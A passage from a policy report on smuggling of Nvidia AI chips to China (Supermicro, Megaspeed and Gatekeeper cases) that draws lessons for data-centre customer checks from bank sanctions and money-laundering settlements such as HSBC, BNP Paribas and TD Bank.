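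According to the indictment, the scheme began around October 2023, so it ran for about two and a half years before the arrests. The Justice Department did not explain in its announcement what first led investigators to Company-1. The charges came only three months after the December inspection, so BIS may already have suspected the company by then. If so, the inspection helped the investigation even though the officer was looking at replicas, because staging them gave prosecutors an obstruction charge.

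### Megaspeed and the missing customer

The accusation against Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company whose Malaysian subsidiary is Speedmatrix, is less definite. The US government has neither charged the company nor said publicly that it diverted chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Megaspeed had no revenue in 2023 and $294 million in 2024, while its assets rose from $33 million to $3 billion, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). Its sole owner is Swiftdata, another Singapore company, founded in October 2023. The same two Singapore citizens are the only officers listed for either company. A supplier who looked up Megaspeed's owner would have found a local company with local officers, much like the Kuala Lumpur company in the suitcase case.

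The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) described the inquiry in an unusual joint statement on 16 November. Commerce opened it in 2024 after its own monitoring for chip diversion found suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

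The departments issued the statement to rebut reports by The New York Times and Bloomberg that the inquiry stalled or changed hands after Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators in August 2025, according to 吳 (2026), in *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導*. The departments describe the transfer to prosecutors as the ordinary next step after the end-use check. But their chronology has no dated event after June 2025, so it doesn't show whether the inquiry paused.

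BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List a week after the statement and about 17 months after the end-use check. The listing covers everything subject to American export rules, and BIS will presume against granting any licence. But BIS listed Megaspeed and six other companies because of a "significant risk" that they were "being or becoming involved" in diversion, and the rule does not say that diversion had happened, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out. BIS needs much less evidence for a listing than prosecutors need for a conviction, yet the listing came well over a year after Nvidia's private refusal to sell.

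One of the other six companies is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Reuters has since reviewed records of 110 internal contract approvals at Megaspeed from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion in total (AsiaOne, *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier*, 2026). One entry is for a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and another is for a $1.52 billion order of 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Both amended an existing agreement with Apex to supply computing power.

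Each entry works out at about $3.45 million per system, which is too much for an eight-chip server but plausible for the 72-chip racks that Megaspeed advertised. If the systems were racks, 440 would hold about 31,700 chips and 615 would hold about 44,300. The first figure would be close to the 36,000 chips ByteDance planned for Malaysia, and the second would be above it. The entries may overlap, so they can't be added together without more detail. They are contract approvals and do not prove that every rack arrived.

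The matching prices also suggest that the "deposit" covered the full cost of the machines. Large cloud customers often pay in advance, which is not improper in itself. But the more of the hardware's price a customer pays up front, the more the arrangement looks like a purchase on that customer's behalf, and the 2023 ownership test arguably covered such purchases. The records don't show who used the computing power or whether any hardware reached China. Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted chips in violation of American restrictions.

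Some of this was on file long before the blacklisting. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) cites Malaysian corporate records showing that Speedmatrix pledged IT and network equipment to Apex in an agreement dated 18 June 2024. Culper Research drew attention to the connection in May 2026. Its wider claims warrant caution because it is a short-seller that stood to gain if Nvidia's shares fell, but anyone can check the pledge. A supplier that searched Speedmatrix's filings in late 2024 could have learned that an Alibaba company held security over the equipment, which a search of Megaspeed's shareholders would not have revealed. Ownership checks can therefore miss a Chinese customer that financing checks would find.

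Megaspeed's suppliers raise a similar problem. AsiaOne reports that Megaspeed bought equipment from Aivres Systems, a California server maker with ownership ties to Inspur, which the United States blacklisted in 2023. In December 2026, more than three years after that blacklisting, Nvidia said it was still vetting Aivres and had no plans to supply the company.

In November 2026 Megaspeed announced an audit of its own stock to account for all its restricted chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Nvidia had earlier found about 50,000 fewer chips at Megaspeed's sites than Megaspeed had imported. An audit could narrow that gap if it produced sales contracts, shipping papers and working machines. A list of serial numbers would not be enough, given what happened at Company-1's warehouses.

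The host governments have moved cautiously. Tom's Hardware reports that Malaysia is investigating whether hardware imported by a Megaspeed subsidiary went on to other countries, though Malaysia's trade minister said in the same week that there were no plans to investigate Speedmatrix. Both can be true if Malaysia is examining only exports, which its permit covers, and not who rented the machines. Singapore's police have been investigating Megaspeed for suspected breaches of domestic law since at least October 2025. Wong (2026), in *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*, reported from the prime minister's visit to Canberra that Singaporean officials were checking end users and documents.

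### Singapore's case over 917 servers

In a separate case, Singapore has gone further and charged an executive, a Chinese national, over purchases of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips, Tom's Hardware reports. If each server held eight chips, the total would be about 7,300.

In Singapore's server cases, the check at issue is the buyer's declaration to the supplier about where the machines will go. Prosecutors must prove that the buyer lied, but not that the machines reached China, so these cases are narrower than American ones and in one respect simpler.

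Buyers in Singapore therefore have a defence that they would not have in the United States. A company that truthfully told its supplier it would rent the servers to Chinese customers would not have committed fraud under Singapore law. The supplier might have refused the sale or needed an American licence for it, but that would have been a matter for the American authorities.

### Buying inside the United States

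Leaks can begin inside the United States, although the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases could suggest that they begin in Southeast Asia. In Operation Gatekeeper, an American investigation made public in December 2025, the smugglers bought their chips in the United States, where a sale to a domestic customer needs no export licence.

Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Hsu's shell company bought the chips from the computer maker Lenovo. More than $50 million of the money came by wire from China.

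The Wire China reconstructed the deals from court papers. Lenovo's compliance team asked who would use the first batch, which was 60 circuit boards holding about 480 H100s. Hsu named an American company, but the real buyer was in Shenzhen. A courier collected the boards in North Carolina in November 2024 and flew them from New York to Singapore and on to Hong Kong. Lenovo said the buyer had falsified its identity and paperwork, and nothing in the court papers indicates that Lenovo took part.

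For the second deal, Hsu told Lenovo that the user was an AI company in Thailand. BIS agents detained the first shipment in Atlanta in February 2025, but the group continued the trade by a different route. Workers in warehouses around New York allegedly opened Lenovo's shipments and covered the Nvidia labels with the invented brand name "SANDKYAN". The group then allegedly sent the chips to Canada, listing them as "adapters" in the paperwork. The defendants in the Supermicro case are instead accused of putting real labels on fake servers.

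In early May 2025 somebody told BIS about pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse. An undercover agent visited two days later, and agents then secretly removed the chips. The smugglers apparently believed that thieves had taken them and offered a $1 million ransom. BIS played along, let a team inspect the goods under surveillance cameras, received the money and detained the chips again when three lorries came to collect them. Two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, have pleaded not guilty to taking part in the scheme.

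The payments were easier to trace than the goods. A Hong Kong logistics company wired Hsu's firm $1.5 million on 15 January 2025, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit. Funds from Hong Kong would have given a seller told the end user was Thai good reason for suspicion, but Lenovo saw only a payment from an American company. The bank that received the wire could see where the money came from, but probably not what it was buying.

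### Which warnings came first

The dates show how slowly the authorities interrupted each trade, even when somebody had noticed it early.

| Case | Alleged or admitted start | Earliest known warning | Supply stopped | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan's sales to Libya | 1997 | Intelligence sources | October 2003 | About 6 years |
| ZTE | January 2010 | Packing list obtained by Reuters, 2012 | April 2018 | Over 8 years |
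| Company-1 (Supermicro servers) | October 2023 | Supermicro's own shipment holds | March 2026 at the latest | Up to 29 months |
| Megaspeed (no diversion proved) | 2024, when purchases surged | Commerce Department monitoring, 2024 | June 2025, by Nvidia | 6 to 17 months |
| Gatekeeper | October 2024 | Shipment detained, February 2025 | May 2025 | 7 months |

People with inside knowledge supplied some of the best evidence. Tinner and ZTE's lawyer worked inside the organisations they exposed, and whoever told BIS about the New Jersey warehouse at least knew what was on the pallets. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Wire China that this person had acted "out of the goodness of their heart". Grunewald supports a bill in Congress that would encourage whistleblowers in export cases, and thinks BIS should be able to pay them a share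 of the penalty. Such rewards would work well against chip smuggling, since moving thousands of servers takes many people who gain little from keeping quiet. Staging the August audit alone took about a hundred people.

Finances also gave early warnings, but these are harder to interpret. Company-1 and Megaspeed both grew from modest customers into enormous ones in a year or two, but so did Aolani, ByteDance's Malaysian supplier, in a deal that Nvidia had no objection to. Sudden growth is a good reason to examine a buyer but poor evidence of a crime. A pledge of the equipment to a Chinese company's subsidiary, or a payment that passes through a shell company unchanged, is better evidence of who the real customer is.

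Shipping records were most useful when someone compared them with other evidence. The ZTE packing list was damaging because it named both the American products and an Iranian buyer. Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records before visiting Megaspeed. Shipping papers are weak evidence on their own because they are the first documents smugglers falsify, as Hsu did.

Inspections came last, and Company-1 staged the two it received. They still had some value, because deceiving an inspector is a separate crime that is often easier to prove than the export. But the buyer usually knows an inspection is coming. Company-1 had time to hire a crew, and the New Jersey agent succeeded partly because nobody expected a visit.

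Even the quickest of these cases took longer than a 90-day training run. BIS detained Hsu's shipment about four months after the first purchase, and the warehouse tip came three months after that. The delay matters less for smuggled hardware than for rented compute, because chips that reach China remain useful for years and stopping the next consignment still limits how many arrive.

### Why prosecutions cannot give a leakage rate

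A leakage rate is the number of diverted chips divided by the number shipped. Prosecutions give a poor estimate of the number diverted, and the number shipped also has to be worked out.

Commerce and Justice count 17 defendants charged in six investigations under the Trump administration. If those six were half of all the schemes, the total would be 12, and if they were a tenth, it would be 60. The court papers give no basis for choosing between these figures. Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, asked "how many more like them are there?" about Gatekeeper, which operated in the country where enforcement is strongest.

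The cases also differ too much in size for an average to be meaningful. Gatekeeper involved at least $160 million, while Company-1's purchases came to about $2.5 billion, nearly 16 times as much. A single indictment in March 2026 multiplied the total value of the known cases. Uko (2026), in *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, reported the October 2026 arrest of a California technology executive over $300 million of servers allegedly routed through Malaysia and Singapore. Other cases are far smaller. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an alleged attempt to obtain "millions of dollars' worth" of chips and send them through Thailand.

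The value of diverted hardware is uncertain even within a single case. Company-1's $2.5 billion of purchases may include servers that stayed in Southeast Asia, while the $510 million that prosecutors trace to China covers only a few weeks. In Gatekeeper, the $160 million includes attempted exports, some of which agents intercepted.

The number of undetected diversion schemes can't be estimated by comparing those exposed by informants with those exposed by customs screening. Epidemiologists sometimes estimate total cases this way, roughly by multiplying the lengths of two lists and dividing by the number of cases on both, but the lists must be independent. These are not, because officials who receive a tip start looking at the company's shipments, and a detained shipment leads them to the company's associates. The government also rarely reveals whether the tip or the detention came first.

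The number of prosecutions depends on enforcement as well as on smuggling. More charges could mean more smuggling, more investigators or a decision to prosecute more people as a deterrent. The Wire China reports a steady loss of BIS staff since the start of 2025, which could reduce the number of cases even as smuggling grew. Schemes that began in 2026 may not reach a court until 2028, so case counts will always understate smuggling in the latest year.

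Prosecutors can also charge only the people and conduct that the law reaches. All four defendants in the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* lived in the United States. The Supermicro indictment refers to Company-1 by that pseudonym and does not charge the company's Chinese customers. Cloud rental, which may be the largest channel, was mostly not a crime, so it produced no criminal cases however much compute passed through it.

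## Compliance failures at banks

For decades, banks have had to establish who their customers are and how those customers use their accounts. Their record is the longest test of the know-your-customer method that BIS now expects of data centres. It is unusually well documented because a large bank that settles with the American authorities often signs a statement of what its staff did and knew, with extracts from their emails. These statements cover only banks that were caught, so they show how checks fail but can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

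### Five banks, six settlements

American law reaches foreign banks mainly through the dollar. When a Sudanese importer pays a French supplier in dollars, the money normally moves between accounts at banks in the United States, a step called clearing. A foreign bank clears dollars through its own New York branch or through an account at another bank, called a correspondent account. Software at the American end screens each payment message for sanctioned names and countries. The American bank does not know the foreign bank's customers, so it depends on what the foreign bank writes in the message. A chip supplier similarly depends on a data centre's description of its customers.

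| Settlement | Years of misconduct | Money involved | Penalties | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSBC, 2012 | Mid-1990s to 2006 (sanctions); 2006–2010 (drug money) | About $660 million; at least $881 million | $1.9 billion | A task force tracing drug money |
| Standard Chartered, 2012 | 2001–2007 | About $250 billion in disguised Iranian payments | $667 million | An investigation by New York's bank regulator |
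| BNP Paribas, 2014 | 2004–2012 | At least $8.8 billion for Sudan, Iran and Cuba | $8.97 billion | Questions from the US Treasury and New York prosecutors |
| Standard Chartered, 2019 | 2008–2014 | Over $600 million, mostly Iranian | $1.1 billion | The bank's own disclosures and a second investigation |
| Danske Bank, 2022 | 2007–2016 | About $160 billion through US banks | About $2 billion | A whistleblower |
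| TD Bank, 2024 | 2014–2023 | Over $670 million from three laundering networks | About $3 billion | Apparently, cases against launderers who used it |

These amounts are not comparable. Standard Chartered's $250 billion covers every Iranian payment it disguised, including some that would have been legal if it had been open about them, because until November 2008 American banks could pass on certain Iranian payments between two foreign banks. The drug-money and TD figures cover only funds that investigators tied to particular criminals. *Danske Bank to Pay $2 Billion Fine for Defrauding US Banks* (Shome, 2022) reports the $160 billion that went through American banks, while Retail Banker International puts all the suspicious transfers from Danske's Estonian branch at around €200 billion.

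Outsiders or whistleblowers exposed most of these cases. A whistleblower's complaint led to Danske's internal inquiry, according to Willkie's *Danske Bank reaches $2 billion global AML settlement* (2022). *BNP Paribas to Plead Guilty and Pay $8.9 Billion*, a page by the law firm Getnick & Getnick, also traces the BNP case to a whistleblower's tip. Standard Chartered is a partial exception because it revealed more Iranian business itself, though only while under a 2012 agreement with prosecutors, according to American Banker's *Standard Chartered to pay $1B to end probes of Iran business*.

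### Names removed from payments

HSBC, Standard Chartered and BNP Paribas all removed the details that the American software was meant to detect. From the 1990s, sanctioned banks added notes such as "do not mention Iran" to their payment instructions, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2012) on HSBC. The notes sent the payments into a "repair queue", where staff at HSBC's European arm routinely deleted the details by hand before forwarding the payments to New York. Standard Chartered's most senior managers approved the same practice, also called "repair", according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Consent Order Under New York Banking Law §§ 39 and 44* (2019). Until 2004, BNP's internal policy barred staff from naming Sudanese entities in messages to American banks. Its employees stamped many of the payment orders "ATTENTION: US EMBARGO",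 according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* on the bank.

A bank could also hide a customer without deleting anything. It sent the recipient's bank a message with the customer's name, and moved the dollars through New York with a second message that named only the banks. HSBC's American arm complained from 2001 to 2006 that it could not screen these "cover payments", but managers at the parent company ignored the complaints. The message format now generally requires the customer's details in both messages.

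BNP's Geneva subsidiary used other banks to hide dollar payments for Sudanese banks. A Sudanese bank moved dollars to an account that an Arab bank held in Geneva. Both accounts were at BNP, so nobody in the United States could see the transfer. A day or two later the Arab bank paid the real recipient through New York in its own name. BNP staff encouraged the delay so that investigators could not match the two transfers. In 2005 a compliance officer counted nine of these "satellite banks" whose only business with BNP Geneva was clearing dollars for Sudanese banks.

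A data centre can hide a customer in similar ways, by signing its contract with a local subsidiary or an intermediary. An intermediary is more like the satellite banks, which were real banks that would have passed a check of their own identity. Borrowing from the change to payment messages, BIS could require every contract in the chain, from the owner of the servers to the last reseller, to record the final customer's ultimate parent. People could still hide the customer, but they would have to make a false statement rather than stay silent, and Singapore already prosecutes false statements.

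### Weak branches abroad

HSBC bought a large Mexican bank, Bital, in 2002, although HSBC's head of compliance saw "no recognizable compliance or money laundering function" there. HSBC expected to need one to four years to fix this and had still not finished in 2010. Its Mexican arm also offered dollar accounts that were nominally in the Cayman Islands. An audit in January 2006 found that more than half of the Cayman accounts it examined lacked proper customer information. The number of Cayman accounts then grew from about 1,500 to 35,000 by 2008. Drug traffickers deposited so much cash at the Mexican branches that they designed boxes to fit the teller windows.

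HSBC's New York operation gave Mexico its lowest risk rating until May 2009, so its monitoring software skipped more than $670 billion of transfers from HSBC's Mexican arm. HSBC also had a formal policy of not running customer checks on its own affiliates, although American law made no exception for affiliates.

Danske's Estonian branch ran a business line that let customers living outside Estonia move large sums with little oversight between 2008 and 2016, according to Orrick's *Danish financial institution fined $2 billion for anti-money-laundering compliance failures* (2022). Danske's American correspondent banks were trying to check on a foreign partner, and Danske's crime was defrauding them by saying its controls were better than they were.

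A regional data-centre operator would be in a similar position if it bought a half-built site in Johor or Jakarta along with its customer list. Head office may have excellent procedures, but the staff who know the tenants work at the site. If the company exempts its own subsidiaries from checks, as HSBC did, a restricted customer can get in through the site with the weakest screening.

### Logging in from Iran

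Standard Chartered's online banking is the closest parallel to remote access to compute. Between November 2008 and 2012, more than 100 customers made dollar payments while logged in from Iran and other sanctioned countries. A compliance officer in Dubai had warned in May 2010 that the bank could not tell whether a customer was in Iran when making a payment. In March 2012 compliance staff found dozens of clients reaching dollar accounts from Iran. The IT department replied that it could block Iranian internet addresses "if the business agrees", but the managers concerned did not agree. The bank did not fully block the addresses until July 2014.

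Payment orders also came in by fax, and many carried Iran's +98 dialling code in the header. Staff suggested several times in 2010 that the bank flag or reject these faxes. Business managers in the United Arab Emirates complained about the burden, and a senior sanctions officer dropped a plan for regular sampling. When the bank finally blocked the faxes in May 2014, the work took less than a week.

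A data centre could log or block Chinese internet addresses about as cheaply as a bank could, but the benefit would be smaller. A customer can route its connection through Singapore, a restricted customer may have staff in Kuala Lumpur, and a permitted one may have staff in Shanghai. Login addresses are a reason to ask more questions about ownership, and an operator that collects them and does nothing creates evidence against itself, as Standard Chartered did.

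### Warnings that nobody acted on

The banks often had the information they needed. BNP handled payments for a company in Dubai, and BNP's customer file showed that an Iranian citizen owned the company outright through an energy group in Tehran. In December 2011 a British bank blocked one of the company's payments and told BNP it would no longer deal with the company. A German bank rejected another payment a month later. BNP kept processing the company's dollar payments until November 2012, handling about $586 million after the British bank's warning.

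Standard Chartered had a similar customer, also a Dubai company with an Iranian owner. In April 2010 another bank rejected one of the company's payments, saying it had consulted the Treasury's sanctions office. The next day a Standard Chartered manager in Dubai searched online and in the bank's files and found the Iranian connection within hours. A senior sanctions officer in Britain let the payment through anyway, because the owner had told a relationship manager that the business had no links with Iran. Standard Chartered did not move to close the account until March 2012.

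In both cases, the bank collected the information it needed but then made the wrong decision. Checks worked better at the other banks, which had no profitable relationship with the customer. A payment passes through several institutions, each with its own reason to refuse it. A rented cluster usually has one operator, which wants the rent, and no equivalent of the British bank. The nearest substitutes are the server supplier, the landlord and the operator's lenders, and none of them sees who logs in.

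Other banks generated more alerts than their staff could properly review. In 2008 four employees of HSBC's American arm had to review 13,000 to 15,000 alerts about suspicious transfers every month, which left about three minutes for each. The bank later raised the number of reviewers to about 430. TD did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume, or about $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024, so those transactions generated no alerts, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024).

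Even after a bank decided to close an account, closing it could take years. In December 2008, HSBC's Mexican arm had about 675 accounts waiting for closure on suspicion of money laundering, some of them since 2005, and customers went on using them. TD let more than $5 billion pass through accounts after it had decided to close them. A data centre that took years to remove a customer would act too late to stop a training run, which may need only 90 days.

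Selective reviews can work if banks complete them. In May 2011 a compliance officer asked Standard Chartered's Dubai branch to review 19 trading companies, but the branch reviewed only five. Two of the other 14 were responsible for about $100 million of illegal payments, roughly a sixth of the total in the 2019 settlement.

### What staff gained by looking away

In annual self-assessments, the TD executives in charge of anti-money-laundering controls listed running the programme within a "flat cost paradigm" among their accomplishments, according to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024). FinCEN is the US Treasury bureau that enforces money-laundering rules. From 2017 to 2019, the bank's spending on these controls stayed roughly flat while its assets grew much faster. HSBC froze compliance hiring in 2007 to raise its return on equity.

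Some customers also paid bank employees for help. One laundering network gave TD employees gift cards worth more than $57,000 so they would keep processing its cash deposits. A relationship manager at Standard Chartered in Dubai took money for a car from the owner of an Iranian front company. After the bank closed that company's account, the manager helped it open another under a different name and advised leaving the old email address and phone number off the forms. A colleague told another customer that "if you change the company name then we can reopen another account". The data centre in the suitcase case gave its Chinese customer almost the same advice.

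BNP mainly wanted to keep its relationship with Sudan. Its Geneva subsidiary held about half of Sudan's foreign currency assets, and its letters of credit covered about a quarter of the country's exports. Compliance staff and senior executives knew that the payments broke the embargo. At a meeting in September 2005, one of the executives dismissed the Swiss compliance officers' objections and asked that nobody take minutes. In July 2006 the compliance department approved continuing the business because "the commercial stakes are significant".

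Large customers matter even more to a data centre than to a bank, because an operator that has built a hall for ByteDance may have nobody else to fill it, while a bank that drops one client loses a small part of its income. Salespeople paid by the number of racks they rent out should therefore not decide whether a tenant's ownership documents are good enough. The Supermicro case suggests that the compliance team may also need protection from the board.

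### What supervisors and sister companies could not see

Authorities in one country have trouble monitoring a bank branch in another. Estonian officials were responsible for overseeing compliance with money-laundering rules at Danske's branch there, while Danish officials supervised the bank as a whole, so neither had complete information. BNP began an internal investigation for American prosecutors in early 2010 but gave them no meaningful documents from Geneva until May 2013, and those were heavily redacted because of Swiss bank secrecy. The delay made it much harder to charge individuals or the satellite banks.

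Legal differences between countries made this worse. A US jury awarded $20.75 million to three Sudanese plaintiffs who said BNP Paribas had helped to finance the regime that harmed them, as Peters & Peters reports. BNP Paribas (2025) replied that the transactions complied with European and Swiss law. A Malaysian operator could likewise say that renting chips to Alibaba was legal in Malaysia.

Parts of the same company can also fail to share information. HSBC's Mexican arm reported its problems to the parent in London, whose chief executive knew of them, but nobody told the American arm that cleared the Mexican arm's dollar transactions. When the American arm's general counsel found out in 2010 and asked why, the parent's head of compliance replied that HSBC did not "air the dirty linen of one affiliate with another". At TD, important parts of its American compliance programme reported to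 an executive in Canada. In 2024 the Federal Reserve ordered TD to move the parts responsible for complying with American law to the United States, according to BankersOnline.

BIS has fewer ways to monitor a Johor data centre than the American authorities had to monitor banking in Geneva. It doesn't supervise the operator, and it needs Malaysia's cooperation to visit. It could require usage records as a condition of a licence, but that wouldn't bind operators that don't apply for one, which are the ones it most needs to monitor.

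### How much the checks catch

Statistical evidence suggests that business moves to the least supervised branch. In *Freeze! Financial Sanctions and Bank Responses* (2023), Matthias Efing, Stefan Goldbach and Volker Nitsch used German central bank records to show that banks in Germany cut their business with countries after sanctions on people or companies there. The same banks' foreign affiliates tended to increase their business with those countries if the affiliates were in places with weak standards against money laundering.

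The affiliates may have acted lawfully, because sanctions usually name particular people and companies, and an affiliate could have served others in the same country whom head office had become too nervous to serve. Even so, location affected how companies with the same owner, and presumably many of the same policies, behaved. The remote access rule covers American-controlled chips in any country abroad, which in principle removes the advantage of moving a Chinese customer from a site in Singapore to one in Thailand. The move would still be worthwhile if Thai officials asked fewer questions.

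Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020) gives the best-known estimate of what banks' checks achieve overall. Pol divided the money that authorities confiscate by an estimate of the money that criminals make, and calculated that the controls affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances. He also calculated that they cost over a hundred times more than the authorities recover from criminals.

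Both the numerator and the denominator of the 0.1% figure are weak. Nobody can measure criminal income directly, and the global estimates rest on small, old samples. The amount confiscated also leaves out most of what a good check would do, because a criminal who cannot open an account, or who pays a launderer 10% to get round the rules, loses money or opportunities without the state recovering anything. So 0.1% is a poor estimate of how much illicit money the controls stop or discourage, but a better guide to how little the authorities recover. Under compute controls, recovering chips would help little if they had already been used to train a model.

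One of TD's cases allows a better calculation because investigators later learned its full extent. A fraudulent property investment scheme moved more than $300 million through the bank between 2018 and 2023. TD began to report it only after a law enforcement inquiry in 2021, and those reports covered about 1% of the suspicious activity. In 2024 it went back and reported about 98%. TD had the information all along, but nearly half of the transactions involved cheques, which it did not monitor.

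Banks have a much harder search than data centres. The $881 million of drug money at HSBC was about 0.13% of the transfers and cash from Mexico that the bank failed to monitor. HSBC's American arm processed more than 100 million wire transfers in four years. A data centre may have only a few dozen customers renting more than 12 million TPP at a time, and one person could read all their contracts. This is the best reason to expect customer checks to work better for large clusters than they have for money laundering. But having few large customers does not help a data centre detect one that takes many rentals below the threshold from different operators.

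### Fines, monitors and dismissals

BNP had a clear warning that it risked a fine. In December 2005 American regulators fined the Dutch bank ABN AMRO $80 million for hiding sanctioned customers in payments. A month later a BNP compliance officer told senior colleagues that BNP had a similar practice. BNP then moved about $6.4 billion for Sudan between July 2006 and June 2007. Its penalty in 2014 was 112 times ABN AMRO's, but its executives could not have expected that in 2006. How well a fine deters people depends on how large they expect it to be, and until 2014 BNP's executives had reason to expect one the bank could afford.

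Large fines may have changed this. Cyrus Vance, then Manhattan's chief prosecutor, said that seven such cases since 2009 had produced a "fundamental change" in how banks worked, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $8.9 Billion*. Vance was hardly neutral, but the TD case does differ from the earlier ones, because prosecutors accused the bank of neglecting its checks rather than of having a policy of falsifying payment messages. A huge fine is probably better at stopping deliberate evasion, which some executive has to approve, than neglect, which saves a little money each year and may never be discovered.

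Fines increased banks' compliance spending. HSBC's American arm increased its full-time staff on money-laundering controls from 92 in January 2010 to about 880 in May 2012, and it spent about nine times as much on those controls in 2011 as in 2009. More staff can review more alerts, but these figures do not measure how much more dirty money the staff found.

Outside supervision achieved more while it lasted. From 2003 to 2006, a written agreement with regulators required HSBC to improve its customer checks. Within a year of the agreement ending, the bank had fewer compliance staff than its own plans required. Standard Chartered assured New York's regulator in November 2011 that it had greatly improved its controls. Under a 2012 settlement, the regulator installed a monitor, an outside expert who reports on the bank's progress. The monitor found that the rules in the bank's software missed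 many high-risk transactions, which led to another settlement in 2014 with a $300 million penalty.

However, the monitor did not quickly end the logins from Iran. The bank blocked them only after the regulator and other agencies began investigating payments it had handled since 2007. Prosecutors had agreed to suspend their case for two years as long as the bank met their terms, but they kept extending the agreement. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice on Consent of Amended Deferred Prosecution Agreement* lists five amendments before the one in April 2019. Standard Chartered broke sanctions law both before and after 2007 and never lost its New York licence, so a repeat offender could reasonably conclude that it was unlikely to lose its own.

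TD was also a repeat offender. FinCEN had penalised it in 2013 for failing to report transactions in a large investment fraud, and blamed poor staff training. The failures in the 2024 case had begun by 2014. FinCEN now requires a four-year monitor and, for the first time, an independent review of which employees were involved or failed to raise concerns (FinCEN, 2024).

Individuals have rarely faced penalties as severe as their employers'. Thirteen employees had to leave BNP, including its group chief operating officer. HSBC took back bonuses from its most senior compliance officers and replaced most of its leadership. Standard Chartered dismissed seven people, and a former employee pleaded guilty to conspiracy, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Standard Chartered Bank Admits to Illegally Processing Transactions*. BNP waited until December 2011 to tell the government about an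 American executive who had helped with Iranian business, eight months after the time limit for charging that person had expired.

It is hard to tell whether punishing individuals works, because so few senior people have faced it, but the argument for it is strong. BNP's shareholders paid the $8.97 billion, while the executives who overruled its compliance officers kept the revenue and the relationships. Fines on companies would deter even less in the data-centre trade, where a small company may close once BIS blacklists it and its directors can register another. A ban on the directors themselves, or their prosecution, would be harder to escape.

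### Losing access to the dollar

The American authorities' strongest threat against a bank is to stop it from clearing dollars, but they have been reluctant to do this to the biggest banks. When HSBC settled, a senior Justice Department official said the aim was "not to bring HSBC down" or to cause an economic shock, according to the Los Angeles Times' *HSBC to pay $1.9 billion to settle U.S. money-laundering case*. Washington was similarly reluctant to let its chip ban destroy ZTE.

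New York's regulator gave BNP a narrower version, suspending dollar clearing for a year for the business lines most involved. It had proposed the suspension as a condition of letting BNP keep its New York licence, Firstpost reports, citing Reuters. Authorities can cut off a few departments without endangering the whole bank, so bankers have more reason to believe the threat.

Even an enquiry from the authorities could change behaviour quickly. BNP continued its Sudanese business despite years of internal warnings and several legal opinions. In May 2007 officials from the Treasury's sanctions office met BNP executives in New York and raised concerns, and in June the bank decided to stop. But the officials had asked about Sudan, and BNP kept clearing dollars for Cuban customers until 2010 and for the Iranian-owned company in Dubai until 2012.

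BNP also showed in 2004 that a bank can get round a supervisor that watches only one point. After regulators criticised its New York branch, it sent most of its Sudanese payments through an unrelated American bank without telling that bank who was paying. A law firm had wrongly suggested that this might protect BNP from penalties. Operators that now rely on a lawyer's narrow reading of the chip rules are taking the same kind of risk.

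Banks under pressure often drop whole groups of customers. HSBC's American arm ended 109 correspondent relationships because of the risk, and the group sold 42 businesses and left nine countries from 2011 as it applied a more consistent approach to risk. Danske left Russia and the Baltic states in 2019. Withdrawal removes the bank's exposure, but the customers may move to a bank that checks less. If big data-centre companies refuse every customer with a Chinese connection, lawful and unlawful customers alike will move to smaller hosts, where BIS will find it harder to see them.

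### Whether a chip supplier has the same power

A bank needs dollars every day, so an American clearing bank has a chance to stop it with each payment. But a data centre depends on its chip supplier mainly when it buys chips, so if Nvidia stops selling to an operator, the chips already installed keep working and the operator's customers can finish their training runs.

The closer banking parallel is the cap that the regulator of national banks placed on the assets of TD's American business, a rare step according to VoterVoice's *NJ's TD Bank pleads guilty to US charges, will pay $3 billion*. Cutting off new chips would similarly let a data centre keep running but not grow, which mainly hurts an operator that wants to expand.

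Chip suppliers do have one advantage over clearing banks in that they are harder to replace. BNP could replace its New York branch with another American bank within weeks, whereas an operator that loses Nvidia has few good alternatives, and the other American designers must obey the same export rules. But a clearing bank sees every payment that passes through it, even if the customer's name is missing, while Nvidia sees the order but very little after delivery unless the operator lets it inspect. Nvidia also earns far more from a large sale than a bank earns from passing on a payment, so it has more reason to accept a plausible explanation.

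Washington could help enforce compute controls by threatening to cut off lenders' access to dollars. Small operators can seldom buy thousands of chips with their own cash, and a lender that feared losing its dollar access would want to know who was going to rent the chips. The American threat to banks over Russian trade cut Turkey's exports to Russia within weeks. The remote access rule threatens data centres and host countries but not their lenders.

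## Field experiments on customer checks

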